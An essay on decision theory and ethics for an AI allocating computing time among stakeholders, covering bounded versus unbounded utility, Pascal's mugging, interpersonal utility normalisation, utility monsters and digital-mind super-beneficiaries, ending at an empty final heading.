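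A defender of unbounded utility has to deny that such principles hold for lotteries with infinitely many parts, or refuse to rank those lotteries. But the reasons for accepting the principles for two parts, or for a thousand, do not seem to depend on the number being finite. The troublesome lotteries are also hard to exclude, because any ordinary prospect combined with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a St Petersburg game has infinite expected utility too. Christiano thought that a committed defender might have to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

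### The price of a bound

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that bounded utility has serious drawbacks, so these arguments don't settle whether to treat every insatiable preference as though it had a ceiling. In the paper's opening story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, and then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

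Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call someone who takes every trade *reckless*, because they prefer an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain to any sure thing. Someone who stops at some point is *timid*, because they sometimes refuse any increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The only other option is to deny that "better than" is transitive. For people who maximise expected utility, recklessness amounts to having a utility function with no upper bound, and timidity to having one with an upper bound.

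A bound also has odd effects on ordinary gambles. Suppose that 10 billion years of happy life would bring a timid person's utility very close to the bound. In one gamble, a fair coin is tossed, and the person gets those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. In a second gamble, they get 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The timid person prefers the first gamble, because the extra years add less utility than the extra second takes away.

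If the total value in the world is bounded, what one should do now can also depend on remote facts that nobody can influence. Suppose a moral view assigns the world a value of 1 − e^(−x), where x is the number of billions of good lives ever lived anywhere. Another billion good lives adds about 0.00003 if there have already been 10 billion, but about 22,000 times less if there have been 20 billion. An AI weighing this view against Ana's need for computing time would give the view almost no weight if astronomers found that a distant civilisation had flourished long ago. As Beckstead and Thomas object, it is implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could become trivial just because many good things once happened in remote galaxies.

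Even with a bounded utility function, the better option can be one that helps only in a very unlikely case. In another of their examples, historians in a utopia are almost sure that the past was good, but cannot rule out a conspiracy that hid its horrors. The utopians can choose an option that helps everyone alive a little if the past was good, or one that helps a few people if it was terrible. The second option can be better because the world is far enough below the bound for a benefit to add much utility only if the past was terrible.

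The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the other horn of the dilemma. He defends fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of vast value can be better than a certainty of great value. This is nearly the same as recklessness. He argues largely from what people have to accept if they reject fanaticism, and one of his arguments is a version of the objection about remote facts. Derek Parfit made a similar point in 1984, when he said that research on ancient Egypt cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. According to a summary of Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill cite the paper in reply to one of the strongest objections to longtermism, which is that longtermism lets small probabilities of enormous value decide what we should do.

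Accepting recklessness also has disturbing results. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are very confident, but not certain, that no technology could produce infinite value. They can build an extremely good finite utopia or keep looking for such a technology. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly all their resources on the search, even as they grow more confident that it will fail.

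Our intuitions about such enormous numbers may be unreliable, which weakens the objection to recklessness and some of the objections to timidity. A floor on utility seems harder to defend than a ceiling. An extra year of suffering does not seem to matter less because there has already been a lot of it, and anyone whose utility is near the floor would have little reason to avoid making things much worse. A stakeholder who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible therefore has an insatiable preference that is at least as reasonable as a bounded one. Because bounded and unbounded utility functions both have serious problems, an AI has no good basis for treating an unbounded one as a sign of irrationality.

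### A ceiling that is out of reach

Bounding a utility function may also make no practical difference. In the *Better Futures* essay introduced earlier, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views that put an upper bound on the value of the universe as a whole. On leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe and might be infinite, so humanity can probably affect only a tiny fraction of its value. Over such a small range, a smooth curve is almost a straight line. People who hold such a view should therefore treat value as roughly proportional to the resources humanity uses, as total utilitarians do.

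The same is true of Cora's computing time. If her utility were 1 − e^(−x/1,000,000), it could never exceed 1, but her hundredth unit would still be worth 99.99% as much as her first. She would be as hard for the AI to satisfy as when her utility was exactly linear.

A designer could instead bound the value of the difference that humanity makes, ignoring whatever exists elsewhere. If the bound is low enough, value levels off at an amount of resources within our reach. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such a view can rank one option above another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value and a better chance of reaching some. The result also depends on whether goods and bads share one bound or have separate bounds. With separate bounds, using even one part in 10²² of the resources within our reach for bad ends could wipe out more than half of the achievable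 value. Someone with this view would no longer have an insatiable demand for creating good things, but would want almost unlimited effort to go into removing the last traces of harm.

### One unbounded stakeholder among many

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that one stakeholder's unbounded utility function can make the AI's unbounded too. Suppose that the stakeholders and the AI all maximise expected utility, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever at least one stakeholder finds it better and none finds it worse. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, with a positive weight for each. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if one function in such a sum is unbounded, so is the sum, and whoever maximises it is reckless. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but Harsanyi's original subject was a social planner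 serving many people, which is the AI's position.

In the first section, the AI counted each of Cora's units as 0.01 and gave Ana 10 units, Ben 30 and Cora 60, for a total utility of 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.6. Suppose the AI could instead stake all 100 units on a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing 300 billion units for Cora. The project's expected utility is 3, so the AI would choose it, and all three people would almost certainly get nothing.

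Giving Cora less weight does not remove the problem. If the AI counted her units a thousandth as much as before, the project would need to offer about 200 trillion units instead of 260 billion before the AI preferred it. As long as her weight is above zero, a large enough prize would still make the AI prefer the project. A bound would help, because if Cora's utility could never exceed 1, a one-in-a-billion chance could add at most a billionth to the total.

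A similar weakness would let a stranger take advantage of the AI by promising an astronomical reward in return for a few units. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a "many muggers" reply that keeps classical decision theory. It resembles the old objection to Pascal's wager that for every god who might reward belief, there might be another who rewards something else. If refusing the stranger is about as likely to lead to an astronomical reward as giving him the units, the two possibilities may cancel out. With an unbounded utility function, however, they would have to cancel almost exactly, because even the slightest imbalance between such enormous rewards would determine the AI's choice.

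The AI could also ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Taken literally, this fails because we can divide any outcome into versions that are each too unlikely to count. For example, a one-in-two chance of ten happy years is made up of many slightly different ways those years might go, each very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by having the agent ignore the best and worst extremes of each gamble, except to break ties. Even then, with a threshold of 0.00001, an agent would give up any guaranteed prize for a 0.000011 chance of a sufficiently large one.

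Thresholds raise a further problem for an AI that serves many people. If it ignores a one-in-a-million danger for each of a billion users, about a thousand of them will be harmed. To avoid this, it would have to apply the threshold to its policy as a whole rather than to each case.

### Bounded utility can still use up everything

An agent that wants one particular thing done may still use every resource it has, even if its utility function is bounded. Suppose its only aim is for a certain calculation to come out right, with a utility of 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Each 10 units of computing time used for checking cuts the chance of an error to a tenth. The agent has a 99% chance of success with 20 units and 99.9% with 30. If it had no other use for the extra 10 units, it would use them for checking, and then 10 more to reach 99.99%. If it controlled 100 units, it would use them all,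 leaving a one in ten billion chance of an error, and it would do the same with a million.

The agent has bounded utility and a modest goal, but its preference for computing time is insatiable because more time can always make it a little more certain that it has achieved the goal. Giving an AI a bounded utility function or a single finite task would therefore not, on its own, limit its use of resources. The AI would have no reason to stop at 99% certainty unless using more resources had a downside that it cared about.

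Other people's needs can give the AI a reason to limit what it gives the agent. Suppose the AI divides resources among the agent, Ana and Ben to maximize the sum of their utilities. Raising the agent's share from 60 units to 100 would only reduce its chance of an error from one in a million to one in ten billion, while the same 40 units would give Ana and Ben everything they need. The AI would therefore leave the agent with 60. The division would be the same even if the AI overestimated the agent's utility by a factor of a thousand, because the returns from checking fall so quickly. Ana and Ben are protected because the AI counts their needs and extra units soon do very little for the agent. The ceiling on the agent's utility would not protect them by itself, as the nearly linear bounded function above showed.

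### Which gambles an AI may decline

The arguments against unbounded utility all concern gambles, and most of them need prizes with no upper limit. Dividing 100 units of computing time involves no gamble. The person in the first section who needs 1,000 units would make the same choices here as Cora, and none of the arguments from Savage, McGee or Christiano would apply to that person. Giving Cora nothing because her utility is unbounded would therefore be arbitrary dismissal.

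The AI has grounds for declining some gambles on Cora's behalf. It can refuse to rank St Petersburg games, as Wakker's theorem allows, and it can refuse to stake Ana's and Ben's units on a one-in-a-billion project. It can do both without claiming that Cora is wrong about how good the prize would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone can hold a linear view of value and still accept a rule against taking fanatical gambles. They add that rating such gambles so highly seems intuitively wrong, but an AI can adopt the rule without settling whether it is. The AI should apply the rule to everyone. If it refuses a one-in-a-billion chance for Cora but would take the same chance for Ana with the same loss to the others, it is again treating Cora worse without a reason.

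A rule against long shots doesn't prevent capture when there is no risk, as in the original division of the 100 units. A ceiling far above the available stock doesn't prevent it either.

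## Putting different people's preferences on one scale

To maximise total utility, an AI has to know how many of Cora's units of computing time are worth as much as one of Ana's. The AI can't work this out from their choices, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, complaining that anyone adding up different people's happiness "might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Some methods of comparison use only people's preferences and the list of available options, so an AI could apply them without first judging whose wants matter more.

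### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem, which the previous section used to show how one stakeholder's unbounded utility can make the AI's unbounded too, also gives a reason for adding utilities in the first place. Because the AI maximises expected utility and must go along with the stakeholders whenever their preferences don't conflict, the weighted sum follows in four steps:

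1. When all the stakeholders are indifferent between two lotteries, the AI must be indifferent as well. Its utility for a lottery therefore depends only on their utilities.
2. Let a coin decide between two lotteries. Each stakeholder's utility for the coin toss is the average of their utilities for the two lotteries, and the AI's is the average of its own two. The same goes for any other odds.
3. The only functions that always turn averages into averages in this way are weighted sums, perhaps with a constant added.
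4. The AI must favour any change that helps one person and harms nobody, so every weight is positive.

The theorem does not determine how large the weights are. In the first section, the AI valued each of Cora's units at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2, and Ben got all he needed or nothing depending on which value it used. All three versions of the AI satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions. The weights also change with the scales. If we measure Cora's utility in units, her weight might be 0.01, and if we measure it in hundreds of units, the same AI gives her a weight of 1. According to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018), one of the economist Amartya Sen's main objections was that nobody can determine the weights independently of the utility functions they apply to.

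Sen and John Weymark also deny that the theorem supports utilitarianism. Cora's choices between gambles fit the function x, but her well-being might rise only with the square root of x. Adding up the utilities we infer from gambles would then not give us total well-being. Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, denying that "well-being" has an independent, precise quantitative meaning that the utilities could fail to match.

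Even if Greaves is right, someone has to choose the weights. The philosopher John Broome doesn't see this as a gap, because he thinks choosing the weights is how we compare people's well-being. As Nebel explains his view, we make the comparison by judging whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another. That may be true of a person thinking about ethics, but Ben would want to know why the AI's designer judged one of Cora's units to be worth 0.05.

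### Range normalisation

One answer is range normalisation, which gives everyone a scale of the same length by setting each person's worst feasible outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Economists call the rule that adds up these scores relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) derives the rule from weakened versions of the axioms Kenneth Arrow used to prove that no satisfactory voting rule exists.

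Although Cora always wants more, she has a best outcome to set at 1 because the AI has only 100 units. The possible divisions consist of three amounts, none below zero, that add up to at most 100. This set is closed and bounded, so any continuous utility function has a highest and a lowest value on it. Cora's are 100 and 0, so each unit is worth 0.01 to her. A few insatiable preferences are exceptions. A logarithmic utility function falls without limit as the amount approaches zero, so a person with that function has no worst outcome unless the AI guarantees everyone some minimum.

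In the first section, valuing Cora's units at 0.01 each gave Ana 10 units, Ben 30 and Cora 60. A larger stock gives Cora a better best outcome, which lowers the value of each unit on her scale:

| Stock | Value of one unit to Cora | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cora gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.025 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 30 | 960 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 10 | 30 | 999,960 |

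This prevents the capture described in the first section. If Ana's marginal utility fell steadily to zero at her tenth unit, she would still get 9.5 units from a stock of 100.

The top row is less comforting, because there the rule gives the same result as serving Ana and Ben first. A unit is always worth 1 divided by the stock to Cora, and it is worth more than that to anyone who needs less than the whole stock, so Cora never comes ahead of such a person. The rule doesn't dismiss Cora arbitrarily, though, since it would treat a satiable person who needed 1,000 units in exactly the same way.

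Range normalisation also bounds Cora's utility, so the AI would no longer stake all 100 units on the previous section's one-in-a-billion chance of 300 billion units for her. But the prize becomes her best feasible outcome, so each of her ordinary units is worth only one 300-billionth while the gamble is available, even if the AI never takes it. Anyone who needed fewer than 300 billion units would then come before her.

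Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, supports these weights with the axiom that giving everything to one person should be equally bad whoever that person is. Giving Ana all 100 units produces a utility of 1, so giving them all to Cora should also produce 1, which makes each of her units worth 0.01.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, start from conflicts between two people. They measure how strongly someone prefers an option by the change in probability that would be equally good. For Ana, one more unit is as good as a rise of 10 percentage points in her chance of getting everything she needs instead of nothing. For Cora, it takes ten more units to match a 10-point rise in her chance of getting all 100 instead of nothing. Under their impartiality axiom, the AI should be indifferent when two people want opposite things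 equally strongly by this measure and nobody else cares. It must then treat one more unit for Ana as equal to ten more for Cora.

In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) derive the same rule by adding three axioms to Harsanyi's. The agreement among these derivations supports the rule less than it seems to, because Segal's axiom and Karni and Weymark's measure of strength both come close to assuming that everyone's scale should be equally long. Karni and Weymark themselves call their defences of the measure contentious, and say that the rule treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they do not. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought that assuming equal capacities was a matter of ethical principle rather than science.

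### Variance normalisation

The range depends only on a person's best and worst outcomes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to give each person's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from that person's mean. To do this, the AI subtracts each person's mean from their utilities and divides the results by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

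The two rules can give different results. Suppose the AI can choose from only three schedules, and the one that includes everyone leaves 25 units idle. The table lists figures for Ana, Ben and Cora in that order, and the totals use unrounded values.

| Schedule | Units | Range-normalised | Total | Variance-normalised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10, 15, 50 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 1.41, 0, −1.14 | 0.28 |
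| Ben and Cora | 0, 30, 70 | 0, 1, 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.71, 1.22, −0.16 | 0.36 |
| Cora only | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −0.71, −1.22, 1.30 | −0.63 |

Range normalisation picks the schedule for everyone, and variance normalisation picks the one for Ben and Cora. Ana gets either all she needs or nothing, so her utilities have a large standard deviation relative to their range. Dividing by it leaves a gap of 2.12 between her best and worst outcomes, compared with about 2.4 for each of the others.

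MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend their rule with the principle of equal say. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and the principle is that theories in which the person has equal confidence should have equal influence on the decision. A theory that gave every option the same rating would have no influence, so they measure influence by the distance between a theory's ratings and the nearest set of equal ratings. With three options, each theory's ratings are a point in space and the sets of equal ratings form a straight line. The ordinary distance from the point to the line is proportional to the standard deviation of the ratings, so equal influence means equal variance. If distance is instead measured by the largest difference on any single option, equal influence means equal range.

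The second argument treats influence as voting power. A theory's voting power is how much better the decisions become, by that theory's own standards, when it gets slightly more weight and the other theories' recommendations are unknown. Only variance normalisation makes this improvement the same for every theory. Measuring influence by how often the extra weight changes the decision, regardless of the size of the improvement, would lead to another rule.

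Their best argument against range normalisation is the example of Sophie, who has a murderer at her door and can save her family by lying. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in an absolutist view on which lying is always wrong. The absolutist view puts nearly every act into one of two categories, so range normalisation treats the lie as being as bad under absolutism as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. Under this rule, Sophie should tell the truth even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. An AI that used the same rule could give too much weight to one stakeholder's all-or-nothing demand.

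The choice between the rules makes no difference in the original problem, where the AI can divide the 100 units in any way. If the AI treats every division that uses the whole stock as equally likely, a unit is worth about 0.42 to Ana, 0.10 to Ben and 0.04 to Cora under variance normalisation. Ana again gets 10 units, Ben 30 and Cora 60.

### Options that nobody would choose

Both rules make the AI's choice depend on options it will not take. Under range normalisation, the AI chose the schedule for everyone, and the schedule that gives Cora everything came last. If we remove that last schedule, Ben's worst outcome rises from 0 to 15 units and Cora's best falls from 100 to 70. Ben and Cora then each rate their joint schedule at 1 and the schedule for everyone at 0. Ana does the reverse, so the AI switches to the schedule for Ben and Cora.

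To find out whether Ana prefers one schedule more strongly than Ben prefers another, we have to see how each of them ranks those schedules against other things. Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids this. Dhillon and Mertens argue that any comparison drawn from people's preferences has to violate the condition. They therefore drop the part of it that stops a group's choice from responding to how strongly its members feel. Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* similarly notes that no normalisation satisfies the condition unless it lets one party dictate the result.

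Some violation may be unavoidable, but it can mean that a person gets less when there is more to share. Suppose Ben and Cora share the stock of computing time without Ana, and each of Cora's first ten units is worth 10% more to her than each later one. With 30 units, those first ten are worth 0.0355 each on her normalised scale, against 0.0333 for each of Ben's, so she gets 10 and Ben gets 20. With 33 units, Cora's scale has to cover more units, so her first ten are worth only 0.0324 each. That is less than Ben's 0.0333, so he takes 30 and she gets 3, seven fewer than before.

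MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would avoid such shifts by normalising across all the decisions the AI might face, using the average range or variance. If the AI expected a stock of 100 units on half of all days and 900 on the rest, Cora's average range would be 500, and each unit would be worth 0.002 to her every day. They also show that normalising each decision separately can lead to circular choices. With only two options, range normalisation becomes a majority vote. If Ana ranks three plans ABC from best to worst, Ben ranks them BCA and Cora ranks them CAB, an AI comparing two plans at a time prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

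Averaging over decisions requires the AI to know roughly how often it will face each one. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that people often won't know this, but reply that they are describing what makes a decision right, not how to make one. This reply is little help to a designer, who has to tell the AI how to decide. The method also fails if very large stocks are likely enough to make the average infinite, as in the St Petersburg game, because each of Cora's units would then get zero weight.

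The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks the scale should cover everything a person has conceived of, whether or not it is feasible. According to a summary that he has called accurate, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Hausman 1995) argues that if well-being is only the satisfaction of preferences, two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off, because neither has any preferences satisfied. This makes the scale from 0 to 1 the only correct one for preferences with a top and a bottom, but he thinks comparison is impossible when there is no top. On his view, the AI's figure of 0.01 for Cora is useful for sharing out 100 units but doesn't measure how well satisfied she is.

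Hausman does not recommend the rule, which counts people as worse off for being good at imagining bliss. He concludes that well-being cannot be the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail, and that his demand that comparisons be ethically acceptable would also count against other plausible accounts of a good life.

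### What an equal say leaves out

Suppose Ana needs 10 units to sort her holiday photographs and Ben needs 30 to run his mother's heart monitor. Range normalisation gives each finished job a value of 1. If only 30 units were available, the AI would sort the photographs first, because they need fewer units. Averaging over decisions helps a little. Ben would give up a great deal elsewhere to keep the monitor running, so the AI would treat this decision as unusually important to him. But averaging still can't account for the possibility that Ben has more at stake in his life as a whole than Ana does.

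One can defend this on grounds of fairness. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that a statistical rule need not describe how strong people's preferences really are. We might adopt it because it would be unfair to let the person with the most intense preferences dominate, or because no fact about relative strength exists and people still need a way to agree. The fairness defence is weakest in cases like the heart monitor, where Ben isn't trying to dominate anybody. An AI with good evidence of what each job is for could reasonably use that evidence to adjust the weights, though its designer would then have to defend the adjustments.

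In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) raise three objections to methods that give everyone an equal say on the basis of their preferences alone. These methods might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. They also ignore the emotional side of desire, which we normally use to judge how much people want things. Finally, they give powerful parties with good alternatives the same weight as parties with neither power nor good alternatives, so the powerful may refuse to cooperate.

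The obvious reply to the thermostat objection is to decide who counts before normalising. A commenter on the summary of Hausman's article objected that, under the rule, a bacterium going from its worst state to its best would matter as much as a human doing the same. Another answered that this follows only if bacteria have morally relevant preferences. That answer works for thermostats, but less well for animals or simple digital minds that might matter somewhat, because multiplying their scales by a half or a tenth means choosing weights by judgement again.

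Shulman and Bostrom consider answering the objection about power by setting the weights through hypothetical bargaining. The best-known bargaining rule, Nash's, needs no common scale. Shulman and Bostrom warn that bargaining comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their bargaining power.

Equal-say methods mostly prevent anyone from dominating through the strength of their preferences, including beings whose gains really are larger. They do much less to prevent anyone from dominating because their preferences take few resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people could design a digital mind to want only that someone press a particular red button at least once. If that takes one unit of computing time, the unit is worth 1 on the mind's scale, ten times what a unit is worth to Ana. Variance normalisation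 can favour such preferences even more. If Ana needed 1 unit instead of 10, each unit would count 10 times as much under range normalisation. Under variance normalisation it would count about 29 times as much, because almost every division would satisfy her and her utilities would vary very little.

Serving one such mind first seems reasonable, since it leaves 99 units for everyone else. But serving a hundred such minds first would use up the whole stock, and Ana, Ben and Cora would get nothing.

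## Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

Range normalisation lets a hundred easily pleased minds use up the whole stock because it treats everyone's best outcome as equally good. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, described the opposite case, in which one being's gains really are far larger than anyone else's. He called such beings utility monsters and used them to argue against utilitarianism:

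1. Utilitarianism tells us to do whatever produces the greatest total utility.
2. There could be a being that always gains more from a resource than others lose by giving it up.
3. If such a being existed, utilitarianism would require everyone else to sacrifice everything to it.
4. That sacrifice would be wrong.
5. So utilitarianism is false.

Nozick raised the case while discussing how people treat animals. He was considering the position that we should maximise happiness when dealing with animals but may never sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. If people are utility monsters compared with animals, always gaining far more from killing an animal than the animal loses, this position permits almost any sacrifice of animals. Nozick thought this made animals too subordinate.

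### High gains and endless gains

Cora is insatiable because her gains never reach zero, but whether she is a utility monster depends on how much she gains from each unit. Suppose the utilities in the example now measure well-being, so that Ana gains 0.1 from each unit she can use and Ben gains about 0.033. Cora is not a monster if she gains 0.01 from each unit, but she is if she gains 0.2.

A satiable being can also gain more than everyone else. If it gained 0.2 from each of the first 100 units and nothing after that, it would take the whole stock of 100, but with 140 units, Ana and Ben would get all they need. Nozick's monster is worse because, however much it already has, it gains more from any sacrifice than others lose.

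In the first section, Cora's taking everything counted as capture because the figure of 0.2 was an arbitrary choice of scale. If Cora is Nozick's utility monster, the figure is a fact about her well-being, and a utilitarian would say that her larger gain gives her a stronger claim. Normalisation therefore can't answer Nozick, because it would protect Ana and Ben only by ignoring what the AI knew about her gains.

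### Can anyone imagine such a life?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replied that Nozick's monster is a "deep impossibility", meaning that it could exist only if the laws of nature, including human nature, were very different. Billions of people would have to live on starvation rations while the monster had everything else, even though a small fraction of its resources would relieve them. This would produce the greatest total only if the monster's life were millions of times as much worth living as the best life we know of. Parfit compared this difference to that between our lives and those of barely conscious creatures, and doubted that we can imagine such a life. If we could, he suggested, we might begin to doubt our right to be treated as the monster's equals.

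Parfit allowed in that book that even a deeply impossible case can partly test a moral principle. He puts the reply more strongly in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004), where he says that we can't test a principle on a case we can't imagine. Richard Yetter Chappell describes a related reply in his blog post *Negative Utility Monsters* (2018). According to this reply, giving everything to the monster doesn't even seem like a good outcome, which suggests that people who think about the case are imagining far too little well-being.

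This reply is much weaker when only a few people are involved. The monster's life has to be millions of times better than ours only because its gains must outweigh the misery of billions. To take all 100 units from Ana and Ben, Cora needs to gain only slightly more than 0.1 from each unit. Her total gain would then be a little over 10, about ten times the most that computing time can do for Ana, which may be unrealistic but is not hard to imagine.

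Parfit also described a utility monster that we can imagine on any scale, a vast population he called Z, whose members have lives barely worth living, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes". Ten billion excellent lives worth 100 each have a total value of 1 trillion, and two trillion lives worth 1 each have a total value of 2 trillion. Total utilitarianism therefore ranks the second population higher, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. He granted that we would never face this choice because our resources are limited, but we can understand it easily enough by imagining that they were different.

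Population Z shows that the total view has a problem with very large numbers, but it does not fully replace Nozick's example. Nozick asked how to treat a being that already exists, while Z is better only if creating extra people is good. Someone who denies that could dismiss Z and still not know how to treat the utility monster.

Another objection is that neither case has anything to do with politics. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) argues that in a real society, small improvements for a hundred other people outweigh a trillionaire's loss. This is a fair description of humans, who usually gain less and less from additional money, but it is not much help to an AI whose stakeholders might include non-human beings.

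### How digital minds could become super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom argue that Nozick's monsters could one day exist as digital minds, which are computer systems with experiences or desires that matter morally. They consider the word "monster" insulting and instead use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They use "super-patient" for a being whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than humans, even if it gains no more from resources. It is controversial whether a status higher than ours is possible, so they concentrate on super-beneficiaries and describe nine ways digital minds could qualify.

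The simplest way digital minds could become super-beneficiaries is by having a lower cost of living. They would not need housing, transport or medicine, and computer hardware keeps getting cheaper. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. David Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, points out that Shulman and Bostrom cite no source for the claim that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive, and suggests checking it.

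Digital minds could also run faster. Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think the value of a longer life depends on these subjective years, not on calendar time. But doubling a mind's speed takes about twice as much hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology. Speed therefore mainly keeps a mind's gains from each extra unit of computing time from falling, rather than making them larger. A human who already has plenty of computing time can do little with another unit, while a digital mind could use it to live longer, so its demand would be almost linear, like Cora's.

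Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans do. Boredom, tolerance and satiety limit human pleasures because evolution shaped them to promote reproduction, not happiness. Designers could leave out those limits and perhaps also create pleasures more intense than any humans can feel. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think such pleasures are possible. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or sexual encounter matters nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure, but an engineered mind could have pleasures as strong as our worst pains.

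Mathers doubts both claims. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever and be unable to do anything else. It would also do badly if a good life needs a balance of different goods. He also suspects that the best way to compare the intensity of feelings in different minds implies that every mind's strongest pleasure is equally intense. A commenter replied that we could change a digital copy of a human brain step by step, making its experiences more intense each time. If each step is a real increase, the final mind has stronger experiences than the first. But the steps might not show how much stronger, and an AI that adds up well-being needs to know that.

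Several of the remaining routes depend on what well-being is. If it means having one's preferences satisfied, easily pleased minds would qualify, such as the one that wants only a red button pressed. Minds with superhumanly strong preferences would also qualify, if the strength of preferences can be compared across minds. If well-being includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, a digital mind could have more of them than any human. It might keep up more and deeper friendships, or pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation.

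The size of a mind could matter too. If well-being rises more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, creating huge numbers of tiny minds is most efficient. If it rises faster, a few giant minds would be best. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship changed near that size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence. Even then, the human brain would probably not be the best design, since much of it processes detailed visual information and blind people are no less aware than anyone else.

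The ninth route is reproduction. People can copy software quickly, so a few digital minds could soon become a vast population. Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse efficiency with total well-being. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that uses resources efficiently, but a large population shows only that digital minds would have a great deal of well-being in total. A million minds that each gain 0.01 units of well-being from a unit of computing time are no better at using it than one such mind.

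Mathers is right about the definition, and reproduction should not be on the list. Reproduction still matters for dividing resources, because it produces a group whose demand never ends, like the growing group in the second section. Under a rule that gives each individual an equal share, such a group can crowd out everyone else even if its members are not especially efficient. If 997 digital minds joined Ana, Ben and Cora, each of the thousand would get a tenth of a unit.

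The case for super-beneficiaries does not depend on any one route, and needing few resources to live would matter on almost any view of well-being. But every route requires that computers can have morally important interests, and some also rely on claims about how to count experience. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, and that subjective time is proportional to computing speed. Someone who rejected either claim would estimate much less total experience from the same hardware.

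### Why rejecting utilitarianism may not be enough

Many moral theories deny that we must give our possessions to whoever would gain the most from them, and forbid anyone to take other people's possessions for that purpose. Shulman and Bostrom argue that super-beneficiaries would cause trouble for these theories too, because ordinary principles of equal treatment could give them stronger claims to state aid and to natural resources that nobody yet owns.

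Their main example is a basic income. Suppose a government has $1 million a month to spend, a human needs $1,000 a month to live, and a digital mind needs $10. If there are 500 humans and 50,000 digital minds, an equal payment would be just under $20, about twice what a digital mind needs and far too little for a human. If the government instead spent each dollar where it supported the most life, the digital minds would come first, because the $1,000 that supports one human would support 100 of them. Once there were 100,000 digital minds, nothing would be left for the humans.

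Mathers replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people consider this discrimination. The government could likewise pay each human $1,000 and each digital mind $10, which would cost exactly $1 million. This is a good answer, but it works only while the population is small enough. If the number of digital minds doubled, meeting everyone's needs would cost $1.5 million, and the government would again have to choose whose needs to leave unmet. It could limit copying, but that would restrict the freedom to reproduce that most people claim for themselves.

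Humans could also argue that it is acceptable to favour their own species, just as states spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. A preference for members of our own community would also cover digital minds who worked alongside us, some of whom might have closer ties to us than human strangers do.

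### Accepting the conclusion

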